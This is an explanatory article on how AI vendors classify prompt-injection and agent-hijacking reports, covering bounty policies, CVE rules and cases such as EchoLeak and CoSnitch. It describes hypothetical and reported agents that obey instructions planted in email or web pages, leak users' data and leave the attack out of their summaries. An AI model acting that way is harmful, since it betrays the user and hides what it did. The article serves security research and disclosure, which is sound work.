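# Product Defect or Accepted Risk: How Vendors Classify Security Flaws in AI Agents

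## AI agents, vulnerability reports and accepted risk

An AI agent is software in which a language model reads material and then acts through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Vendors sell agents that write code, sort mail or operate a web browser for a user. Security researchers look for ways an outsider could hijack these products and usually report what they find to the vendor in private. The vendor may classify a reported flaw as a product defect, which it accepts as its own to fix, or as an accepted risk, a known danger that stays in place because, in the vendor's view, someone has agreed to bear it. That person is usually the user, who installed the agent, configured it or approved its actions.

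### How a message turns into a command

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding finds the actions specified in that text, such as running a program, and carries them out, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

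In a hypothetical case, Nora runs a small bookkeeping firm and has an AI assistant on her laptop that can read her mailbox and run commands. One night she receives an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains a paragraph asking the assistant to collect a client's files and send them to an outside address. Nora never opens the email. In the morning she asks the assistant what came in, and it reads all the messages, runs the commands to collect and send the files, and gives her a summary that mentions the newsletter only briefly.

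This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads, such as an email or web page. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. Nora's attacker needs only her email address, not her password or access to her laptop. The scenario is fairly realistic, since *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

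An AI assistant that obeys instructions in a newsletter is treating data as a command, and older software had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a similar fix in telephone networks, which moved control commands to a separate channel from voices so that callers could no longer issue commands by whistling into the phone.

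A language model receives the developer's rules, Nora's question and the text of the newsletter as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate channel for any of them, and computes which token is likely to come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that "there is only ever 'next token'". He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a stranger can manipulate into using its privileges on the stranger's behalf.

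Developers can label the newsletter as untrusted or put markers around it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that doesn't create a hard boundary, because the model reads them as more text. Some researchers want to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word has a different representation as data than as an instruction. Their models separated the two much better and did better on prompt injection benchmarks, though the separation is still not absolute.

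The attack does not work every time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. One of the 41 scenarios is close to Nora's. In it, a user asks about urgent mail, and a planted message makes the assistant mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as seeing the conversation beforehand and knowing which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often attacks happen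 outside the competition.

Those models date from late 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an August 2026 failure rate of about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against indirect ones. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, though in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The tests differ too much to rank the models by these figures. But a vendor may well receive a report of an attack that fails on most tries, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can permanently reduce the success rate of attacks to zero.

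### From private report to public record

Suppose a researcher finds the weakness in Nora's assistant before a criminal does and looks for a way to report it to the vendor. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out what outsiders may report and under which rules, often with some protection from legal action. A bug bounty programme does the same and also pays. Both list what is in scope, meaning eligible for handling or reward. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% addressed AI security explicitly in their policies.

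If the vendor takes reports, its staff triage them first. They try to reproduce the attack, check whether someone has already reported it, and decide whether it is in scope and which team should handle it. For AI products, they often have poor information to work from. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and found that most forms ask only for the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version and how the reporter accessed the model, because one model is used in many products.

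Triage can also go wrong because of how a report is labelled. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, says in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that he has lost money this way. He imagines an application much like Nora's, in which one planted message could get private data out through an image the application loads, an email the agent sends, or a web request the agent makes. Each route needs its own fix, but he complains that programme managers see "prompt injection" in all three reports and close two as duplicates. In his view, the injection is usually just the delivery mechanism, and the bug is whatever the application lets the model do afterwards. In Nora's assistant, the bug would be its ability to run commands and send files without being asked while it works through strangers' mail.

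A report that passes triage gets a severity score, usually a CVSS score. This rates the flaw from 0 to 10 using a standard set of questions, such as whether the attacker can strike over a network and whether the victim has to do something first. Nora did have to act, but only by asking for a summary of her mail, which is what she bought the assistant for. The vendor then writes a fix while the researcher keeps the flaw confidential for an agreed period. When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.

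A CVE record accompanies the advisory. It is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with an identifier that scanners and security teams use. HackerOne's *CVE requests* explains that on its bounty platform, the identifier follows automatically once the vendor has posted its advisory. If the programme offers a reward, the vendor can pay it as soon as the report is confirmed, whether or not an advisory ever appears.

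No general rule requires a vendor to take all these steps. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, does not require any particular disclosure policy. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) let certain organisations assign identifiers, many of them vendors covering their own products. The organisation with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier or refuse. If it refuses and the flaw is already public, a body higher up in the programme must make its own determination. If the flaw is still private and the vendor sees no vulnerability in it, the researcher has to open a dispute.

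The definition the vendor applies at that point leaves room for interpretation. The CVE Program says a vulnerability involves, among other things, "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and the vendor wrote the explicit policy. Two rules slightly limit the vendor's discretion. It may not refuse a CVE identifier solely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists.

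### What it means to accept a risk

If the vendor calls the flaw in Nora's assistant a defect, the vendor has to fix it. It might stop the assistant from running commands while it reads mail, or make it ask permission first. Calling the flaw an accepted risk leaves the assistant unchanged, and Nora has to decide whether to disconnect her mailbox, watch what the assistant does, or keep using it as before and hope nothing goes wrong.

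Accepted risk has long had a fairly strict meaning in risk management. SNIA's dictionary entry *risk acceptance*, which takes its wording from the international guide to risk vocabulary, defines the term as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and adds that accepted risks are subject to monitoring and review. In an Australian definition, one of the official ones listed in Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance*, the decision covers both the likelihood and the consequences. The newer vocabulary, ISO's *Risk management* (2022), concerns the risks "faced by organizations". So in the standard case, a firm assesses the likelihood and severity of a danger to itself, decides to live with it, and bears the loss if it occurs.

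In the case of Nora's assistant, the vendor decides to accept the risk but Nora loses the files, so "acceptance" may not be the right word. NIST's *risk response* lists acceptance as one option beside avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring a risk, and the vendor's decision looks at least as much like a transfer. However, when a firm transfers a risk to an insurer, the insurer knows about it and charges for it.

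The vendor can reasonably argue that Nora accepted the risk. She installed the assistant, connected her mailbox and allowed it to run commands. Unlike the vendor, she knows what is on her laptop. She also gets the benefit, and a Council of Europe definition in Fraunhofer's list describes acceptance as a willingness to live with a risk in order to secure benefits. Removing every dangerous capability would leave the assistant able to do very little with a mailbox and a command line. The CVE Program supports the vendor on one point. It says that organisations assigning CVE IDs should not count it as a vulnerability when an authorised user makes a well-documented change away from the default settings.

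The researcher's objection depends on whether Nora's acceptance of the risk was informed. She knew that her assistant could run commands, but she probably did not know the actual risk, which is that anyone able to send her an email might run them too. David C defines the exposure as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A user might happily accept an assistant that can run commands but refuse one that could give an attacker that access. Nora's clients are in a weaker position still, since their files were on the laptop and they had not agreed to any of this.

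The official definitions don't settle the matter for either side. In NIST's *Acceptable Risk*, the term covers residual risk to an organisation's operations, its assets "or individuals", as long as the risk is within the tolerance the organisation has set. An organisation can therefore correctly call a risk to other people acceptable, as security staff do every day, but this doesn't mean those people have accepted it. Claiming that a user agreed to the risk requires evidence about what the user knew. The European cybersecurity agency ENISA, again in Fraunhofer's list, ties acceptance to telling the decision makers about the remaining risk, so someone has to tell Nora if she is the decision maker.

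### Four ways a report can end

The researcher, meanwhile, is waiting for an answer. Her report can end in four ways that people outside the vendor often mix up.

| Outcome | Vendor's position | Change to the product | Public notice of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | No defect to fix | None | None required |
| Known issue | Real flaw, already acknowledged | Perhaps later | Varies |
| Fixed silently | Worth changing | Yes | None |
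| Fixed and announced | Defect | Yes | Security advisory, normally with a CVE record |

When a vendor declines a report, that is poor evidence that the attack fails, because the vendor may have reproduced it. The vendor may hold that the attack falls outside its threat model (the attackers and attacks it designed the product to withstand) or that the user accepted the risk. Vendors handle most accepted risks this way.

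A known issue is a flaw the vendor has acknowledged and no longer pays rewards for. To the researcher this feels much like a refusal, because she gets no money and sees no change, but the vendor has conceded that the flaw exists and may be working on it. The label is fair only if the earlier report described the same flaw, which can be hard to decide in cases like Thacker's three routes out of one mailbox.

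A silent fix removes or reduces a flaw without any public notice that the flaw existed. In AI agents, such a fix can be hard to recognise even for the person who found the flaw. If her attack stops working some months after the vendor declined to act on her report, the vendor may have changed its mind, or it may have switched to a newer model that happens to resist that particular wording. A vendor can also pay a reward for a report and still say nothing in public.

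If a vendor keeps a flaw quiet, it also stays out of the catalogue. The CVE Program's rules forbid organisations to assign an identifier to a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless they expect it to become public anyway. MITRE, the programme's secretariat, publishes no records for undisclosed vulnerabilities. The rules do recommend disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their own risk. Nora would be one of those people if her laptop still ran last month's version. With an advisory, she could compare version numbers herself or use a scanner, and learn that she needs the update.

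## How vendors decide whether a report is a defect

The triage engineer who opens the report on Nora's assistant probably has no single official procedure to follow. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do publish rules on which reports they accept or pay for, though, and behind the differences in wording lie roughly the same seven questions:

1. Who is the attacker: the person using the agent, or somebody else?
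2. Whose data or account does the attack reach?
3. Does it cross a security boundary, meaning a separation the vendor promises to enforce, such as that between two users' data?
4. Had the user permitted the action?
5. How much does the victim have to do?
6. Can the vendor's staff reproduce the result?
7. Did the vendor already know?

An unfavourable answer to one of the first questions usually settles the matter. If Nora were tricking her own assistant into writing something rude, for example, the vendor wouldn't go on to ask how many clicks it took. In her actual case, it helps the researcher that the attacker is a stranger, the files belong to her clients, and she did nothing unusual. The questions about the boundary and the permission are harder. The assistant, the mailbox and the files are all in Nora's account on her laptop, and she had allowed the assistant to read mail and run commands,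 so the vendor can argue that every separation it promised to enforce has held. The researcher can reply that the separation between Nora and anyone who can email her failed. Whether the vendor ever promised to enforce that separation depends on its threat model.

### Permission, repetition and prior knowledge

Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a prompt injection in GitHub's coding assistant. The security firm wrote to GitHub in July 2025, but GitHub took reports only through the HackerOne platform, which Tenable could not use, so Tenable submitted the finding to GitHub's owner, Microsoft, in August. The vendor said the problem was not a security issue because it should be mitigated by Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks the user to declare a folder trustworthy before the agent works with it. On this view, anyone who trusts a folder also accepts the risk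 that its files contain instructions to the agent.

Anthropic states a similar position in advance. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files in the working directory without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then execute those files. In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and holds the user who turned the mode on responsible. The policy does not distinguish between edits the user wanted and edits caused by planted instructions. In the product's documentation, Anthropic adds that Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants, and that the user must review proposed code and commands before approving them.

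Reproducing a reported flaw is harder in a language model than in ordinary software, where it is routine. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), written from inside Google, reports that the same input can produce different responses under identical conditions. A flaw may disappear and return as engineers retune the model, and even a clear screen recording is sometimes not enough for staff to reproduce it. When staff try an attack and it fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the researcher did, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

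OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Researchers and staff can both run this test, and it keeps engineers from spending days on a fluke. It is weaker as a measure of danger, because an attacker can send the same email many times. A planted message that works one time in twenty would fail the test, but if the attempts are independent, sending it twenty times gives the attacker about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The low success rates in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues are averages, and the best individual messages may have done far better, so those rates do not show how many real attacks would fall below the threshold.

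Whether a vendor already knew about a flaw mainly affects whether it pays the researcher. Microsoft excludes whole categories of flaw from its Copilot rewards while it is "actively investigating broad mitigations" for them. Anthropic is working on a general fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's approval prompts, and it warns researchers that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. These policies make sense when one underlying error produces many reports. But researchers usually can't check whether the vendor already knew about their particular flaw unless it publishes a list of known flaws, as Google does for its coding tool Antigravity.

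### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a table of vulnerability types in AI systems that its security staff use as a guideline for triage. The staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do:

| What the attacker can do | Victim's part | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None ("zero click") | Critical |
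| The same | One or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the model's output | Not specified | No rating |

So the injection by itself does not count on this scale. Nora's case belongs in the top row if Microsoft counts her stolen files as "another user's data", which it presumably would, since the attacker is a stranger.

Microsoft leaves the severity cell of the bottom row blank and doesn't explain why. The blank might mean that altered output is never a vulnerability, or that staff decide case by case. The difference matters little to a researcher seeking a bounty, because Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays only for flaws rated Critical, Important or Moderate. It could matter more to a user. In the missed-deadline scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, marking the message as read is an action on the user's behalf, while leaving it out of the summary only changes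 the output, even though the omission is what would make the user miss the deadline.

Microsoft also states that extracting a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, "is not considered to be a vulnerability". It does classify extracting another user's input as a vulnerability, and rates it Important if the input is confidential. Microsoft lists harmful content separately, marking issues as in or out of scope without assigning a severity.

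Microsoft's bounty rules base payments on these ratings. Prompt injection falls under inference manipulation, which pays up to $8,000, while information disclosure pays up to $12,000 and code injection up to $30,000. When a report qualifies under several headings, Microsoft pays the highest award. A researcher who shows which data the injection exposed may therefore earn more than one who reports the injection alone, which supports Thacker's view that the bug is what happens after the injection. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft also excludes attacks that affect only the attacker and those that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", and it keeps sole discretion to reject anything it places in an excluded category.

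### EchoLeak and the reports Microsoft declined

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) fits the top row. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could plant instructions in an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. When the user later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data to the outsider. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers.

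EchoLeak is called a "zero click" flaw, but the victim still had to ask Copilot a question, just as Nora had to ask for a summary of her mail. The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts this with a later flaw called Reprompt, which needs no typed request from the victim but does need one click on a link. According to HackingPassion, the attacker's server could keep sending commands after the victim had closed Copilot, and these could extract the victim's location, conversation history and recently accessed files. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026. By the wording of the table, Reprompt would be Important and EchoLeak Critical, even though both expose private data. The ranking makes sense because people can learn not to click on strange links, but they can't use an assistant without asking it questions.

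About a week before that patch, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined. According to a summary by the security company TecnetOne, Russell had exposed the system prompt by direct and indirect prompt injection, got a forbidden file type past the upload check, and run commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft closed the cases because, in its view, the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained unauthorised access to data or higher privileges.

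Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. If one assistant can block them, he argued, Copilot has a validation problem and Microsoft can't blame the nature of language models. This is a good answer to the claim that such behaviour is unavoidable, but it doesn't really address Microsoft's reasons, which concern who is harmed, since a flaw that is easy to fix may still harm only the person exploiting it.

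The upload check gives Russell a better argument. Microsoft restricted certain file types for security reasons, and he got one through. The CVE Program's definition also covers violations of an implicit security policy, and blocking certain files looks much like such a policy. Microsoft can answer that the file only reached an isolated environment where the user was already allowed to work. On the facts TecnetOne gives, that answer seems sufficient for the commands but slightly less so for the filter, because it doesn't explain what the filter was protecting.

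Like Microsoft, the OWASP GenAI project, part of a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, holds that exposure of a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. But OWASP does see a real risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. Microsoft's exclusion has no such exception, so a researcher who found a password in a system prompt would need to report it under some other heading.

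In two later cases, minor weaknesses added up to an attack that Microsoft patched. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* describes three flaws that security researchers at Varonis Threat Labs found in 2026. None was very worrying by itself, but together they let an attacker steal data through Copilot. Microsoft classed the chain as critical, assigned it CVE-2026-42824 and patched it. Varonis had also reported a chain called CoSnitch in December 2025. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* reports that one part of CoSnitch used a web page to plant instructions in the victim's permanent Copilot memory, where they remained even after a password change. Microsoft patched that chain too, as CVE-2026-24301.

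If attackers chain flaws together, a flaw that harms no one by itself may be part of an attack that does. Microsoft waits until someone demonstrates the whole chain. This keeps triage manageable, but the researcher has to do the remaining work unpaid, and Microsoft will not get a report if an attacker finds the missing piece first.

### Google's idea of an abuse risk

Google has a category between a product defect and an accepted risk, which it calls an abuse risk. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define this as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature people want, so Google would rather keep the feature and add protections against exploitation at scale. One of Google's examples is an app that checks which of a user's contacts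 have joined a social network. This helps people find friends, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to build a huge database of people.

The same reasoning applies well to Nora's assistant. Reading mail and running commands are features, and Google's approach would keep both but restrict what a stranger's message can trigger. The vendor would accept some of the risk and take on a duty to reduce it, which is more than it does when it declines a report. Google sets the reward by probability and impact. Under these rules, a likely attack with severe effects earned up to $13,337, and an unlikely one with slight effects earned only a public credit. Probability covers prerequisites, such as access to the victim's device, and the chance that the victim notices the attack.

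Google applied this approach to AI products from October 2023. In its first table of AI attacks, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their account or assets. It accepted reports of system prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information, which is close to OWASP's position. Jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce output its rules forbid, were out of scope when they affected only the user's own session. Brown and Jaycox explained that the harm of such a jailbreak is hard to assess. They added that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which matters because only the first reporter gets paid. They also doubted that anyone could fully mitigate jailbreaks.

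In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated programme. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists, among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* can therefore give the wrong impression, because it reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were not in scope.

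The two accounts are consistent because Google classifies an injection by its effect. It treats an injection that only changes what the model writes as a content issue, which it wants users to report through the product. It pays for reports of "rogue actions", which alter a victim's account or data, and of the theft of sensitive information. A researcher who read only that prompt injection was out of scope might not report an attack that qualifies for a $20,000 reward.

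The reward also depends on which product has the flaw. Reporting an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in flagship products such as Search, Gemini and the core Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 in the standard tier, which includes Google's coding agent Jules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, multipliers can raise the reward for a single report to $30,000. The tiers presumably reflect how many people use a product, but one victim may well lose more through a coding agent than through a search page.

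### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" along with content issues in prompts and responses. Read literally, this could cover almost any prompt injection, since finding one requires adversarial testing. Anthropic's practice had begun to change before the policy's wording did. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger used planted instructions to make Claude upload a user's private data to Rehberger's own account. The article reports that Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable.

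On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sent researchers to its paid public bounty. The bounty policy no longer has the broad exclusion of adversarial testing, but it still excludes "model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic takes reports of jailbreaks by email. It also runs a model safety bounty, which researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part in.

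The new policy still doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so researchers have to infer from its focus on "infrastructure and code" that data theft counts and odd answers don't. Two smaller provisions affect agents more directly. For the first month after release, Anthropic treats a product or feature in beta or research preview as "non-core". And if a report leads only to a documentation change describing a security risk, Anthropic may pay $100 for it. In this way, a reported flaw can become a risk that users are expected to know about, while the product stays the same.

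OpenAI's first bounty, launched in 2023, had a narrower scope. It excluded incorrect or malicious content and pointed researchers towards logins, payments, APIs and plug-ins, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2026 OpenAI added the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers hijacked agents. A report of third-party prompt injection must show that an attacker's text can reliably make a victim's agent perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on particular dangers such as biological risks.

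OpenAI says the new programme accepts issues "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Staff from its safety and security programmes triage submissions together and can move a report from one programme to the other. This gives researchers a route they lacked in 2023. OpenAI can also pay for a report about a hijacked agent without classifying it as a security vulnerability, so a reward from this programme is weaker evidence of an admitted defect than a reward from the security programme.

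Set side by side, the four vendors agree on more than their vocabularies suggest.

| Vendor | Planted instructions that harm a user | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Condition that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical or Important, depending on clicks | No Copilot bounty for content issues, but staff accept reports | Someone other than the attacker must suffer |
| Google | Paid if they alter an account or leak data | Out of scope, with reporting through the product | Reward varies with the product |
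| Anthropic | Data theft reportable | Out of scope, with a separate safety programme | User bears the risk of some permission settings |
| OpenAI | Paid under the safety programme | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns | Attack must work at least half the time |

All four vendors focus on harm to a user other than the attacker, and none pays under these rules for making a chatbot misbehave in the reporter's own chat window. They disagree about reliability, the user's share of responsibility, and whether the result should be called a "vulnerability".

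### What 264 vendors put in their policies

These are four of the largest companies in the field, and they have large security teams. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied a wider group of 264 vendors, taken from product lists in nine AI categories kept by the market analyst Gartner. They looked for each vendor's disclosure rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. For 96 vendors they found no way to report a flaw. They collected 168 documents from the rest, and 48 vendors explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two of them coded the same sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

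They also counted how often policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 9 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 8 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 |

Vendors most readily accept types of flaw that name a harm familiar from older software. They accepted every mention of unauthorised data access but excluded prompt injection, which is one way to obtain such access, in 4 of 14 mentions. A researcher who obtains data through prompt injection might therefore do better to report it as data theft. Vendors also readily accept model extraction, the theft of a model's design or internal values, where the vendor is the likely victim. The numbers are too small to support precise percentages,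 and the label "prompt injection" does not separate attacks on oneself from attacks on somebody else, the distinction that matters most to Google and Microsoft.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the supposed attack was expected model behaviour. Five excluded problems they could not reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Most of these reasons correspond to questions in the triage sequence, but whether behaviour is expected depends on who is judging. An engineer may expect a model to follow instructions in a newsletter, because models work that way, even though the person who bought the assistant does not.

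GitHub was among the vendors that cited low risk, and its policy described a decision to "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". GitHub makes that decision, and its users get the convenience and bear any damage.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups: 46 that clarify how they treat AI reports, 115 that are silent on the subject and 103 labeled "restrictive". That label sounds too harsh, because only 7 of the 103 explicitly refuse AI reports, while the other 96 have no reporting channel for flaws of any kind. A vendor with a silent policy may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a flaw in which prompt injection let an attacker run code on a user's machine, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

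The study's main limit is that it describes written policies, and a vendor's staff may accept what the policy omits or reject what it appears to include. The researchers could not see the rules of private programmes or any internal testing, and they caution that a sample built on Gartner's lists may not represent small vendors with niche products. Rewards give some indication of how seriously vendors take the flaws they accept. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for traditional ones, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

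### Wider scope, narrower entrance

Piao and colleagues' policy data end in August 2025. Since then, Google has opened its dedicated AI programme, OpenAI has begun to pay for agent hijacking, and Anthropic has dropped its exclusion of adversarial testing. The study lists OpenAI among the vendors that accept AI issues only through an unpaid back channel, which is no longer accurate. It probably also understates what the largest vendors now accept when an attack harms someone other than the attacker, but there has been no comparable change for jailbreaks.

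Getting a report read has become harder over the same period, because researchers now use AI to find and write up flaws. According to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, Microsoft paid a record $20 million or more to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344. Part of the rise came from Microsoft widening what counts as a bug halfway through the year. Many of the new reports that other vendors receive are worthless. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's staff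 may now close theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable", and researchers must supply a working demonstration.

A vendor with too few reviewers has good reason to want proof of harm before spending a day on a report. But limits on the number of reports can also delay genuine findings. Apple restricted how many reports a researcher could file and imposed a 30-day wait. The security firm Bynario had submitted 50 bugs in three weeks when it found a serious macOS flaw that let a remote attacker run commands with full control of the machine. Because of the cap, it could not report the flaw quickly. Apple eventually contacted Bynario and patched the flaw.

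## Whether a flaw that cannot be fully fixed is a defect

Vendors sometimes exclude an AI flaw because they cannot patch it. This is a serious reason in the case of prompt injection, since nobody has found a way to guarantee that a language model will never obey planted text. It seems odd to call the weakness a defect in Nora's assistant if her vendor can't remove it, but at least as odd to tell her that nothing was wrong with a program that sent her clients' files to a stranger.

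### A property of language models

The vendor's case is that language models have no separate channel for instructions, so every product built on one is vulnerable to prompt injection. A company that rents the model from a laboratory usually can't retrain it, and the laboratory can't fully train the vulnerability away. Engineers normally use "bug" to mean a mistake that the maker of one product could have avoided and can correct. Prompt injection doesn't fit that description, so the vendor learns nothing new from a report showing only that a model obeyed planted text.

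The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues gives this argument some support. One template, which presented the task as a simulation, worked with tiny changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers think this suggests that the weakness comes from something the models share, such as their training to follow instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects prompt injection cases on his blog, describes similar evidence from an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They found that models judge whose words they are reading partly by writing style. When the researchers reworded attack text so that it sounded less like the privileged text it imitated, its average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

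A weakness that all models share can still be much worse in some of them. In the competition, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. General ability explained little of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on general ability. A vendor's choice of model for a mail assistant therefore affects how often attacks on the assistant succeed.

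A weakness that nobody can remove can still be a vulnerability. David C thinks prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, yet he calls it a class of application vulnerability. In his definition, developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. On this account, the model can be expected to confuse them, and the vendor's avoidable mistake is to build a product that relies on the model keeping them apart.

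### Thacker's distinction and its exceptions

Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases, the bug is what the application lets the model do after an injection. The figure is a bug hunter's impression and not a count, but his examples are convincing. Each of the three leaks in his mail application can be fixed without changing the model. The application can load images only from a few trusted sites, ask the user before it sends an email, and refuse to visit any web address that the user did not supply. Thacker also recommends telling the model to ignore instructions in the mail it reads, but he expects attackers to get round that rule, and a vendor that relies on it will be patching one wording after another.

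The post *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* advises researchers to name a bug by its effect, such as an agent sending unauthorised email, and to leave "prompt injection" out of the report's title, so that vendors don't mistake separate bugs for one. A vendor could quote the post's title when declining a report, but that would reverse the post's argument.

Thacker's exceptions are systems whose answer is what an attacker wants to change. He imagines an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An intruder plants text in the logs that makes the AI ignore a real break-in. The attack leaks no data and runs no commands, so the application can't stop it by blocking those actions. A person could check every log entry, but then the company would have no use for the AI. Thacker also includes other systems that make critical decisions based on outsiders' text without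 oversight.

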